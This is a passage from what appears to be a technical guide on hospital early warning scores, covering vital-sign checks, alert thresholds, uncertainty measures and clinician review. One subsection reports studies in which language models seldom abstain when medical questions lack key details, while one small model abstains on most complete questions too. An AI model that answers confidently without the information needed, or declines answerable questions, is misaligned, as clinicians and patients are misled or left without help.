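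With continuous monitoring, software can do part of the work of a repeat measurement by waiting for more readings. Van Rossum and colleagues took the median over four-minute windows, which removes a single minute of outlying readings but preserves a lasting drop. In live use, such a filter would delay detection of a true drop by about two minutes and hide any shorter one.

### How filled gaps hide a sick patient

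The feverish patient from the first section has a true NEWS2 total of 8. If nobody records the breathing rate of 22, the other readings total 6.

| How the software fills the gap | Breathing rate used | NEWS2 total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, from four hours earlier | 16 | 6 | Urgent assessment |
| Typical value | 18 | 6 | Urgent assessment |
| "Not measured" marker | None | 6 to 9 | Urgent assessment, and a request to count breaths now |

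The first two methods fail to trigger the emergency response and give no sign that a measurement is missing. Carrying the last value forward assumes that the patient has not changed, even though the score is meant to detect change. Inserting a typical value assumes that the patient is like most others. For example, the cardiac arrest model in *Deep learning-based Emergency Department In-hospital Cardiac Arrest Score (Deep EDICAS)* carries the last value forward and, if there is no earlier value, inserts the median of all patients.

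van Rossum and colleagues measured the errors by hiding 5 to 60 minutes of complete recordings and filling the gaps in five ways. The errors were largest when the heart rate or breathing rate was high or the saturation was low, so filling worked worst for the patients who mattered most. Over the longest gaps, carrying the last value forward estimated the two-hour average and trend less accurately than leaving the gap empty. A straight line between the readings on either side generally did best, but live software can't draw one because the second reading has not happened yet. Ward patients often go four hours or more between sets, far longer than any gap in this test.

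### What a skipped test can reveal

Staff choose which patients to test, and a doctor who orders a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, is often already worried. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial score in 6,039 hospital stays in South Korea, 217 of which ended in death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Lactate was missing for 7% of those 217 and for more than 80% of the rest. By these figures, at least 15% of patients with a lactate result deteriorated, compared with about 0.3% of those without one. Part of the difference may come from tests that doctors ordered once a patient was visibly getting worse.

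The researchers also trained two experimental models on vital signs and age. One model's inputs also included whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results. Its area under the curve was 0.849, compared with 0.831 for the other model.

Filling gaps with normal values can look accurate partly because patients without test results are often well. The commercial score does this when it has no earlier result, and its area under the curve was 0.918. When the researchers instead replaced missing laboratory values with ones typical of tested patients, the area fell to 0.883. Doctors had mostly tested the sicker patients, so these replacements made well patients look ill. About 64% of the stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, so the figures may not hold on other wards. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the score.

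The reasoning fails when a test is missing for some other reason, such as a closed laboratory or a busy doctor. Filling in a normal value then hides the illness, and a model that has learned to treat "not measured" as a good sign makes the same mistake. This is especially risky with vital signs. In the Danish data described earlier, patients with neither a pulse nor a blood pressure on record died slightly more often than the others. A gap at night may reflect staffing more than the patient's condition. Sim and colleagues' hospital assessed consciousness only in intensive care, so the software treated every ward patient as fully alert.

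Frequent readings can signal concern, since a nurse who returns after one hour instead of four has probably noticed a problem. If the hospital connects monitors that take a reading every minute, frequent readings no longer have that meaning. A machine-learned score that relied on this pattern could become less accurate even though every reading it receives is correct.

### One rule set and three readings

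The rule set below uses NEWS2 and invented limits. There seems to be little evidence for any particular limits, so a hospital should test its own on past records and count how many readings fail.

| | Possible range | Extreme | Largest change between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 25–45 °C | Below 35 or above 40 | 2 °C |
| Systolic pressure | 30–300 mmHg | Below 80 or above 220 | 40 mmHg |
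| Oxygen saturation | 0–100% | Below 85 | 8 points |

```
FOR each vital sign:
    keep the original entry, whatever happens next
    IF patient identity is unconfirmed:
        mark UNUSABLE; ask for a wristband scan
    ELSE IF there is no reading:
        mark UNUSABLE; ask for a measurement
    ELSE IF the unit is missing or wrong,
         OR the value is outside the possible range,
         OR systolic is not above diastolic:
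        mark UNUSABLE; ask staff to check and re-enter
    ELSE IF age > 1.3 x the patient's observation interval:
        mark UNUSABLE; ask for a new measurement
    ELSE IF the value is extreme, has jumped,
         OR conflicts with another sensor:
        mark QUERIED; send a nurse to repeat it now
    ELSE:
        mark ACCEPTED

minimum = NEWS2 points for ACCEPTED and QUERIED readings,
          plus any points for oxygen treatment
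start the response for that minimum

IF any reading is UNUSABLE or QUERIED:
    keep any stronger response already under way
IF every reading is UNUSABLE:  show "NOT SCORED" and the reason
ELSE IF any is UNUSABLE:       show "INCOMPLETE: at least [minimum]"
ELSE:                          show the total; mark QUERIED readings
IF a request is unanswered after 15 minutes:
    notify the nurse in charge
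```

A nurse enters a feverish patient's temperature in Fahrenheit, as 101.1, in a field that expects Celsius. The system rejects the value because it is outside the possible range. The other readings total 7, which is enough to start the emergency response while the system prompts for the temperature again. When the nurse enters 38.4 °C, the total rises to 8. Withholding the score until the temperature was corrected would have delayed the emergency team, although the temperature added only one point.

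A second patient is due for observations every four hours. The new readings total 4 points, but the latest systolic pressure, 124, is eight hours old. Without an age rule, the old pressure adds 0 points and the screen shows 4, so the next set of observations could be up to six hours away. With the rule, the screen shows "INCOMPLETE: at least 4" and prompts staff to measure the pressure again. It is now 88, which adds 3 points and brings the total to 7. The rule would have accepted the old reading if observations were due every 12 hours.

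An extreme reading can be correct. Ten minutes ago, a third patient had a score of 4 and an oxygen saturation of 96%. The oximeter now reads 60%. This value is possible, so the software flags it for checking but still counts its 3 points, and the total of 7 starts the emergency response. The nurse finds the probe in place and the patient struggling to breathe, and a second probe reads 62%. If a filter had deleted the reading and kept using 96%, the score would have stayed at 4.

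If the probe had been loose, the ward would have called an emergency team unnecessarily. Where probes often slip, the hospital might give the nurse two minutes to cancel the call, as long as the call goes out if nobody answers. The line about keeping a stronger response guards against the opposite error, in which a doubtful normal reading or the loss of an old abnormal one lowers the score of a patient who is still ill.

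### Sending readings straight from monitors

Automatic transfer removes most of the typing and much of the delay in recording vital signs. In the Stockholm study, Skyttberg and colleagues found that readings took an average of 7.7 minutes to reach the record when entered by hand and 0.6 minutes when transferred automatically. Of 200 measurements, 190 reached the record by hand and 196 automatically. The share of correct entries was 95% by hand and 98% automatically, a difference that could be due to chance. A seven-minute delay matters much less than a missed four-hourly round of measurements. The study also did not include breathing rate, which staff usually count by hand.

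The change was larger in a Chinese intensive care unit that replaced paper records with an electronic system that automatically captured monitor data. *The effect of nursing participation in the design of a critical care* reports wrong data in 35 of 500 paper records and 7 of 450 electronic ones, and missing items in 78 of the paper records and 16 of the electronic ones. The comparison does not separate the effect of automatic capture from the effects of the system's other features.

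It is less clear whether patients benefit. Wong and colleagues cite two studies of the same electronic charting system; one found lower mortality and the other found no change. *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations* is the protocol for a randomised trial testing whether automatic transfer leads staff to call the rapid response team when they should, so it has no results.

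Connected sensors also introduce errors, especially on patients who move around. *Remote Home Monitoring of Continuous Vital Sign Measurements by Wearables* followed 20 patients at home after bowel surgery. A median of 15.6% of the heart rate data and 21.8% of the breathing rate data were artefacts, meaning false signals from movement or poor contact. On the Dutch ward, heart rate was available for a median of 86% of the recording time but oxygen saturation for only 46%. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* attributes similar losses to patients taking off the finger probe, dropped Bluetooth connections and short battery life.

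Staff notice these failures. In *Process Evaluation of a Wireless Wearable Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring Intervention*, 37 of 358 sensors needed early replacement, and nurses said technical problems reduced their trust in the system. Some of the Stockholm nurses kept paper notes because values occasionally disappeared. A hospital that connects its monitors therefore needs stricter checks on incoming data than one where nurses type in every reading.

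### When the data stop arriving

A ward that receives no alerts may have stable patients or a broken data feed. The example hospital has about 333 patients at any time, or roughly 14 wards of 24 beds, so its 610 alerts a month come to about 1.5 per ward per day. If alerts arrive independently, a ward will go a full day without one almost a quarter of the time, so its nurses cannot tell an outage from a normal day without alerts. Across the whole hospital, six hours without an alert would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Someone watching the total could therefore spot a complete failure within hours, but by then the hospital would have lost about five alerts, including one correct alert.

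When a patient can't be scored, the display should show "not scored", with the reason and the time of the last valid score. It should not show a blank, a zero or green, which clinicians could mistake for low risk. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a New York hospital system's model that gave clinicians a colour-coded score from 0 to 100, with the lowest-risk patients in green, to help them identify who might soon go home. On such a display, showing an outage as zero or green could make a sick patient look ready for discharge.

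A regular signal can show that the feed is still running. The feed might send one every minute, and each ward display would switch to "not scored" after five minutes without one. The timer has to run on the display because a crashed server cannot send an alert.

The signal shows only that the connection works, because a faulty feed could keep sending it while repeating old readings or dropping one ward's data. To test the whole path, the hospital can send known readings for an invented patient through the system every hour and check that they produce the expected score and alert. It can also count incoming observations by ward. Wong and colleagues used a minimum of two sets of observations per bed per day to judge whether staff were using SEND. By that measure, a 24-bed ward should send at least 48 sets a day. A ward that sends far fewer has a data or staffing problem that needs attention.

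There is little evidence on how often ward feeds fail or how quickly staff notice. *Continuous Noninvasive Remote Automated Blood Pressure Monitoring With Novel Wearable Technology* cites a 20-patient pilot study that traced lost data to Wi-Fi problems and patient movement. In the Dutch recordings, the system reported a displaced or disconnected sensor for 60% of the missing data but gave no reason for nearly all the rest. A hospital has to choose its own time limits, based on how long it is willing to leave patients unscored without anyone knowing.

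When the data feed returns after an outage, hours of delayed readings may arrive together. If the software dates them by arrival, it will treat old values as new and may send a burst of alerts about patients whose condition has since changed. It should sort the readings by time of measurement, score only those still within their age limit, and keep showing "not scored" for any patient without readings that recent until a nurse takes a new set.

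## Setting thresholds for alerts and for uncertain results

Once the readings have passed their checks, a hospital has to decide how high a score must be to alert staff, and what should happen when the software has no sound basis for a score. People often describe both decisions in terms of how "confident" the model is, but they use that word for at least three different quantities.

### Three meanings of confidence

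The first is predicted risk, the model's estimate of one patient's chance of deterioration. A predicted risk of 50% is correct if half of all patients with similar readings deteriorate, so it does not mean that the estimate is uncertain. In a hospital where only 2% of patient-days precede a deterioration, a 50% risk is alarmingly high.

Calibration is the match between stated risks and observed frequencies across many predictions, so staff can't check it on a single patient. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), a study of medical image models, shows why it matters with two imaginary models that are wrong equally often. One reports high confidence even in its errors, while the other lowers its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Only the second model's confidence helps staff choose which cases to recheck.

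The last is uncertainty about the prediction, or how far off the risk estimate could be. Suppose the software shows 8% for two patients. One is a 70-year-old with a full set of fresh readings who resembles thousands of patients in the training data. The other has a rare muscle disease and no recorded breathing rate. The first patient's 8% is a usable estimate, but the second patient's true risk might as easily be 2% or 30%.

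If a patient's risk is high, someone should go to the bedside; if the score is poorly calibrated, the hospital should correct it; and if the uncertainty is high, staff need more information about that patient. A nurse who sees only "confidence: 80%" on the screen can't tell which of these applies.

### When an alert is worth sending

Let p be a patient's risk of deterioration, C the cost of a needless review and M the cost of a miss. Sending an alert costs (1 − p) × C on average, because the review is needless if the patient stays well. Sending none costs p × M. The alert is worthwhile when

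p × M > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

A hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless review should send an alert whenever the risk is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

M should include only harm that an alert could prevent. Some patients would deteriorate whatever anyone did, and nurses would spot others without an alert. The more such patients there are, the lower M is and the higher the threshold should be. Few people can estimate M directly, so it is easier to ask senior nurses and doctors how many needless reviews they would accept to catch one more deterioration in time. Their answer is M / C, and the risk threshold is 1 / (1 + M / C).

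The rule requires a patient's true risk, which many scores, including eCARTv5 and the Epic index, do not reliably provide. A hospital can estimate that risk from its own records by sorting past scores into narrow bands and calculating how often deterioration followed in each. It then sets the alert threshold at the lowest band where this frequency exceeds C / (C + M). For example, if deterioration followed 3% of scores from 45 to 49 and 5% of scores from 50 to 54, a hospital with a risk threshold of 4% would send alerts for scores of 50 and above.

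### Two thresholds at the example hospital

The example hospital's current threshold has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose lowering it would raise sensitivity to 75% and reduce specificity to 88%.

| Per month | Current threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 610 | 1,326 | +716 |
| Correct alerts | 120 | 150 | +30 |
| False alerts | 490 | 1,176 | +686 |
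| Missed deteriorations | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 11% | |

The lower threshold catches 30 more patients but leads to 686 more unnecessary reviews, about 23 for each additional patient. It is better only if missing one patient is worse than about 23 unnecessary reviews, which corresponds to a risk threshold of 4.2%.

The positive predictive value of 11% is misleading here because it combines the new alerts with the old ones. Of the 716 added alerts, only 30 (4.2%) are correct. A committee that accepted the change because 11% of all alerts are still correct would overlook how few of the added ones are.

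Net benefit turns this comparison into a single number for each threshold. With n for the number of patient-days and t for the risk threshold C / (C + M), the formula is

net benefit = (correct alerts / n) − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) equals C / M, so it converts false alerts into the equivalent number of missed patients. Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero. The table multiplies net benefit by the hospital's 10,000 patient-days, which gives the number of correct alerts a month minus the number of false alerts weighted by t / (1 − t). The last column shows the result if staff reviewed every patient every day.

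| Needless reviews that one miss is worth | Risk threshold | Current threshold | Lower threshold | Review everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 71 | 32 | −780 |
| 23 | 4.2% | 99 | 99 | −226 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 110 | 126 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 118 | 144 | 151 |

If one miss is as bad as 10 needless reviews, the current threshold is clearly better, and if it is as bad as 50, the lower one is. At 200, the hospital would do better to drop the score and review everybody. The table can also help settle disagreements about the threshold, since two people may find that they agree on the accuracy figures and differ only about how bad a miss is.

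Even at 23, where the current and lower thresholds tie, the hospital would probably do better with a threshold between them. The alerts added by the lower threshold are correct 4.2% of the time on average, but those just below the current threshold are probably correct more often than those just above the lower one. An intermediate threshold would keep the added alerts that are more likely to be correct and leave out the rest.

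### What staff have time to answer

The rule weights every needless review equally. This approximation is reasonable for the first few alerts in a shift but poor by the tenth, which may take a nurse away from a patient who needs attention.

If each review takes ten minutes, staff spend about 102 hours a month on reviews at the current threshold and would spend 221 at the lower one. The extra 119 hours may be worthwhile. If one in ten missing alerts leads to serious harm, as in the earlier stale-data example, 30 more correct alerts would prevent about three serious harms a month. That is roughly 40 hours of review for each harm prevented, compared with nearly 80 hours for the stale-data check.

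This calculation assumes that staff review every alert. Suppose they can review 30 a day, or 900 a month. At the current threshold, they can review all 610 alerts and find 120 deteriorations. At the lower threshold, they can review only 900 of the 1,326 alerts, and if they take them in no particular order, they will find about 102 deteriorations, fewer than at the current threshold.

Sorting the list by score avoids this loss, because the 610 highest-scoring patients come first and the remaining 290 reviews go to the next highest. This works where one team answers alerts for the whole hospital, as at the St. Luke's hub, but not where each alert goes to the patient's own nurse, who sees only one or two a day and has no list to sort.

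A hospital can also use both thresholds, with a different response to each, as NEWS2 does at 5 and 7. The 610 patients above the current threshold would get a full review. For the 716 between the two, the nurse would take a fresh set of vital signs within the hour and call for help if the readings were worse or the patient looked ill. At five minutes a set, this second tier would take 60 hours a month instead of 119. Nurses would also find fewer deteriorations this way, because a repeat set can look the same even though the patient is getting sicker. If they found 20 of the 30, each one found would take three hours of staff time, compared with four under full review.

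The less demanding response lowers both C and M, so the hospital has to calculate the break-even point for each tier separately. A busy nurse probably couldn't remember more than two or three tiers.

### Repeated alerts for the same patient

The example hospital counts each patient-day once, but software recalculates the score far more often. If it does so every 15 minutes, a patient who stays above the threshold for six hours could set off 24 alerts, most of which would add nothing to the first.

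The system should silence further alerts for a fixed period, say four hours, once a clinician has examined the patient. Tapping "acknowledge" on a phone should not start this period, because people also do that to stop the noise. The silence should end early if the score climbs by a set amount or a vital sign becomes extreme for the first time. A patient with a permanently fast breathing rate, like the one Joshi and colleagues describe, would then stop triggering an alert at every round but could still trigger one for a new problem.

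A second, lower limit prevents repeated alerts when a score hovers around the threshold. If alerts start at 65 and the system resets only when the score drops below 60, a patient whose score moves between 63 and 66 triggers one alert rather than a dozen. This limit is dangerous on its own because a patient whose score stayed at 70 for two days would never trigger another alert. The fixed time limit covers that case by allowing a repeat alert while the score is still high.

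A hospital can test its rule for silencing alerts by replaying scores from past records and counting the deteriorations that occurred during a silent period without triggering a new alert. If there are more than a few, the silent period is too long or the conditions for ending it are too strict.

### One threshold or several

The formula gives the same risk threshold for any two patients with the same costs, but they may need different score thresholds because the same score can stand for different risks. Age had this effect in the Danish data described earlier. Suppose the example hospital's score gave half the true odds of deterioration for patients over 80 and three times the true odds for those under 65. A single cut-off at a stated risk of 4.2% would then trigger alerts at a true risk of 8% for patients over 80 and 1.4% for those under 65. To act at a true risk of 4.2% in both groups,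 the hospital would need cut-offs of about 2.1% for the older group and 11.6% for the younger.

This is a strong argument for treating the groups differently, but it is better to correct the score than to set separate cut-offs. If the developer adds age to the formula, or the hospital recalibrates the output by age, the score means the same thing for each patient and one risk threshold works for everyone. Separate cut-offs leave the misleading score in place. They also require too many thresholds. Three age bands, two sexes and 14 wards would need 84, and most of those groups would have two or three deteriorations a month, far too few to set a threshold.

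Race is a worse basis for a threshold than age because it is only a rough proxy for skin tone, which affects oximeter readings. A more sensitive alert threshold for Black patients would produce more false alerts for those whose readings were accurate and would still miss some whose readings were badly wrong. Better oximeters would reduce the measurement error itself.

People also disagree about whether a fair threshold should mean reviewing patients at the same risk in every group or catching the same share of deteriorations in each group. These aims conflict when the score ranks patients less accurately in one group, because raising sensitivity there could mean reviewing people at 3% risk while leaving people at 4% risk in the other group unreviewed. The first aim follows from the cost rule. The share of deteriorations caught in each group is still worth measuring in hospitals that don't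 set thresholds by it, because it can reveal a group for which the score works poorly.

Thresholds that vary by ward are easier to justify than a single threshold for all wards. A unit with one nurse for every four patients can answer more alerts than a ward with one for every ten, so needless reviews disrupt its work less.

### Measuring uncertainty by comparing models

A threshold acts on the risk estimate, however shaky the estimate is. To find the shaky ones, developers need a separate measure.

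One method is an ensemble. The developer trains several models for the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the records, and runs all of them on every patient. The average is the predicted risk, and the spread is the measure of uncertainty. For the two patients who both showed 8%, five models might give:

| | Five estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patient | 7%, 8%, 8%, 8%, 9% | 8% |
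| Unfamiliar patient | 1%, 2%, 4%, 11%, 22% | 8% |

With a risk threshold of 4.2%, all five models would send an alert for the first patient, but only two would for the second.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (Wang, Henderson and colleagues, 2025), ensembles take longer to train than the main alternative, which runs one model many times with random parts switched off, but they usually give more reliable uncertainty estimates. Wang and colleagues use a third method that needs only one extra model, which reconstructs the patient's original data from the forecasting model's internal summary of them. The reconstruction tends to be poor for patients unlike those in the training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the forecast is unreliable.

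The models in an ensemble can produce similar results and still be wrong, because all five are trained on the same hospital's records and receive the same inputs. If a nurse enters a breathing rate of 18 when it is really 26, the models will produce similar risk estimates that are too low.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a range or list of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, whereas a spread of estimates does not show how often the answer will be wrong. The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Wang and colleagues describe for forecasts of vital signs. For example, a hospital might accept an error rate of 10% from a model that forecasts a patient's systolic pressure one hour ahead.

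1. The hospital sets aside 199 past cases that the developer did not use for training. These are the calibration cases.
2. It runs the model on each one and records an error score, here the gap between the forecast and the actual pressure.
3. It sorts the 199 scores and takes the 180th smallest. Suppose this is 14 mmHg.
4. For each new patient, the software shows the forecast plus or minus 14. A forecast of 104 becomes a range of 90 to 118.

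The position comes from (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180. If a new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, their error is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible positions in the ranking of the 199 earlier errors. In 180 of those positions, it is no bigger than the 180th smallest earlier error, so the range contains the true value 90% of the time. This holds for any forecasting model, but a bad model's ranges will be too wide to be useful. A range of 90 to 118 already covers NEWS2 scores from 3 points to 0.

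In this basic form, the range is the same width for every patient. Wang and colleagues describe a refinement that divides each calibration error by the model's uncertainty about that case, then multiplies the cut-off by its uncertainty about the new patient, so the range is wider for less familiar patients. On two large public datasets, Wang and colleagues' own two methods, which estimate the width from past patients' reconstruction errors, did better than the conformal methods they tested. One worked best on hourly readings and the other on readings taken every minute.

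For a yes-or-no prediction, the error score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for exam questions. The software lists every outcome whose error score would be at or below the cut-off. If the list includes both "will deteriorate" and "will not deteriorate", the model cannot separate them at the chosen error rate, and the system can abstain.

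Only about four of 199 randomly chosen patient-days at the example hospital would precede a deterioration, so a system that called every patient stable would beat the 90% target while missing every patient who deteriorated. Calibrating on 199 past deteriorations instead fixes this. The list will then include "will deteriorate" for about 90% of the patients who do deteriorate, which is the same as choosing an alert threshold with 90% sensitivity. The example hospital would need a month to collect these cases, and a hospital a tenth of its size would need ten months.

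The guarantee is also only an average. If coverage is 92% for nine patients in ten and 72% for the rest, the overall figure is exactly 90%, and the method doesn't identify the patients in the worse group. The guarantee no longer holds when patients change, because the argument about the 200 positions assumes that new patients resemble the calibration cases. An influenza season or a new brand of oximeter can suddenly make that assumption false. Tang and Chen cite earlier work on medical images that found conformal guarantees weaker than they appear when patients or equipment differ from those in the calibration data. This is a problem because unfamiliar patients are the main reason for wanting a measure of uncertainty. A hospital should keep tracking how often the true value falls inside the range and recalibrate when the share drops.

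### Systems that return no answer

COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, predicts sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the record. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model uses conformal prediction to compare each new patient with examples from the training data. If the patient differs too much from those examples, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

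The university then deployed the model in two emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after the change. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5 points), a fall from about 11% to about 9%. Staff also completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments more often.

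This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison hospital and covered only about five months after the change, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. It also tested the model, alert and nurse response together, so it does not show that the "indeterminate" result saved anyone. A version that always gave a risk estimate might have done as well.

More recent work on deferral has continued to use past records. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, built a model that predicts death in hospital from chest X-rays and time series, including vital signs. To make it less certain about unusual inputs, they penalised confident predictions during training on deliberately damaged data, such as reversed time series and blurred X-rays, and on patients whose X-ray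 and record seemed not to match. The system ranks patients by uncertainty so that clinicians can handle the cases it is least certain about. The researchers report that it was substantially more accurate than other methods on the remaining patients.

Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which depends only on the predicted risk p. In bits, it is 0.14 at a risk of 2%, 0.72 at 20%, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. A patient with a well-founded risk of 50% and a patient the model has no basis for judging can therefore get the same entropy, the confusion described at the start of this section.

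Withholding the scores with the highest entropy could seriously harm patients on a general ward. Almost every patient's risk there is below 50%, so ranking patients by entropy is the same as ranking them by risk. If the example hospital withheld the top 5% of scores by entropy, it would withhold those of the patients most in need of an alert. The spread of an ensemble's predictions or a reconstruction error would be a safer trigger, because a patient can have a high risk and a low spread.

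Judging such systems by their accuracy on the remaining patients also ignores what happens to the patients on whom they abstain. The example hospital's system would look much better if it abstained on the 80 deteriorations it now misses, but those patients would still be on the wards, and whether they came to harm would depend on what the staff did next.

### Language models rarely abstain

A general language model can abstain in its written answer, but tests on medical exam questions suggest that it seldom does. Machcha and colleagues used software to remove key details from questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators checked a subset and judged that the model should abstain in 78% of cases, but it abstained in only 13% of those cases. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time.

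The percentages would fit a subset of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on five of those 38. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, which is still low.

In the full results, one model abstained too little and another too much. GPT-4.1 answered 82% of the complete questions correctly. When details were missing and it had the option to abstain, it never did, and its accuracy fell to 65%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abstained on 71% of the incomplete questions when asked to reason step by step, but it also abstained on 60% of the complete ones. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut these rates to 29% and 17%, and an abstention rate that depends this much on the prompt is a poor safety control.

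Newer models may behave differently, but Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They replaced the correct answer option with "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose that option, even when the researchers hid the question.

Asking a model for a probability is also unreliable. Tang and Chen fine-tuned a language model on medical images and asked it to add probabilities to its answers, but none of its 726 replies contained a usable one. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes gave probabilities, but they were all zero.

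None of these tests used ward observations, and a missing breathing rate may be easier to notice than a missing clue in an exam question. Even so, a hospital that sends vital signs to a language model should not rely on the model to abstain. Ordinary software can first check the readings and the patient's eligibility, and withhold the case from the model if either check fails.

### What clinicians do when a model abstains

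Most studies of abstention assume that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, alone or together, and each has its own standard treatment.

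Clinicians had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them either to see all of a model's predictions or to have the likely wrong ones withheld. In place of each withheld prediction, the screen showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition.

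The results below cover only the conditions that the model tended to get wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the AI abstained, about the same as when they saw a wrong prediction and 11 percentage points more than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues report a similar pattern for diagnoses.

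They suggest that clinicians may read "the model defers" as "the model found nothing", despite the instructions, or that the predictions still on the screen may draw attention to those conditions and away from the withheld one. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the miss rate was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

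The experiment has limits that matter for a ward. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may account for some of the later misses, though it would not explain why overtreatment returned to normal. The clinicians were answering a survey, not treating patients. They also saw some predictions while others were withheld, whereas an early warning score gives one number or none. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones, so its overall results would probably be worse.

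A ward nurse who has learned that the system highlights sick patients may take a missing score to mean that the patient is fine.

### What should happen to the patient

When the system abstains from an interpretation, it should assign a task to a named person, with a deadline. The screen should show why the system abstained, because the reason determines what that person needs to do.

| Reason for abstaining | What the nurse does |
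|---|---|
| Reading missing, out of date or doubtful | Takes a full set of vital signs now, so that the software can score the patient again |
| Patient outside the intended use, such as a pregnant woman | Uses the chart meant for that group, and asks why the patient was in the system |
| Patient unlike those in the training data | Works out NEWS2 from fresh readings, examines the patient and records whether they seem to be getting worse |

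NEWS2 uses fixed scoring rules, so it is a useful fallback when a model abstains because its training data lacked similar patients, though NEWS2 has blind spots of its own. The nurse should call for help if the NEWS2 total reaches the usual limits or if the patient looks ill. On the screen, "Risk unknown: examine the patient by 14:20" is harder to misread than "the model defers to you". As with the measurement checks, an overdue task should go to the nurse in charge. Staff must never scale back a response already under way because the model abstained.

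A hospital can use the alert rule to decide whether every unscored patient also needs a full review by a doctor or the rapid response team. Suppose the example hospital's system abstains on 200 patient-days a month. If 12 of them precede a deterioration, the risk in this group is 6%, which is above the 4.2% threshold for a hospital that considers one miss as bad as 23 needless reviews. The hospital should then respond to an abstention as it would to an alert. If only four precede a deterioration, the risk is the hospital average of 2%, and fresh vital signs and a nurse's examination are enough unless they reveal a problem.

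Nobody knows this figure at the start, but the hospital can estimate it during silent running by following up the patients on whom the system would have abstained. Until it has that estimate, it should treat abstentions as alerts, which in this example would add 200 reviews to the existing 610. If staff cannot manage that many, the system is abstaining too often for them to use it safely.

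## Designing clinician review that can catch errors

A clinician who oversees an early warning score needs to catch both alerts for stable patients and scores that stay below the alert threshold while a patient gets worse. The example hospital has 490 false alerts and 80 missed deteriorations a month. If staff review patients only after an alert, nobody checks on those 80, and sensitivity stays at 60% however good the reviewers are.

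### Calling for help without an alert

Doctors could review every patient the software leaves unflagged, but they would do about 117 reviews for each deterioration found (9,390 / 80). The hospital needs triggers that find sick patients with fewer reviews per deterioration. It already has routine observations, staff concern and family concern, and each should be able to start the same response as an alert, whatever the software's score.

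Routine observations protect patients only if nurses take them on a schedule that doesn't depend on the machine-learned score. If nurses skipped a round because the score was low, the hospital would have no new readings for checking or updating the score.

Staff concern can reveal problems that measurements miss. ICT&health's *AI maakt verpleegkundig instinct zichtbaar en meetbaar* describes a 2024 study of COVID-19 patients by Kelly Gleason of the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing. The researchers looked for patients whose oximeter reading was normal but whose blood gas test showed low oxygen. In the hours before the test revealed the problem, nurses voiced concern about these patients 46% more often than about stable patients, even after the researchers adjusted for other vital signs. An early warning score would have used the same falsely normal reading. The finding is a reason to respond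 when nurses are worried, but it does not show how often their concern was justified.

Relatives know how a patient normally talks and behaves, so they may notice new confusion, which scores 3 points on NEWS2, before a nurse who has just met the patient does. Since 2024, hospitals in England have been introducing Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff ask a separate team for an urgent review. Whoever answers the phone should not ask for the patient's NEWS2 score before sending help, because the patients who most need this route have low scores.

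If these calls bring timely help to 30 of the 80 missed patients, the hospital reaches 150 of its 200 deteriorating patients, or 75%, the same share as with the lower alert threshold in the previous section. Even if only one call in ten were justified, staff would answer 300 calls, fewer than half the 716 alerts a month that the lower threshold added.

### Four conditions for useful review

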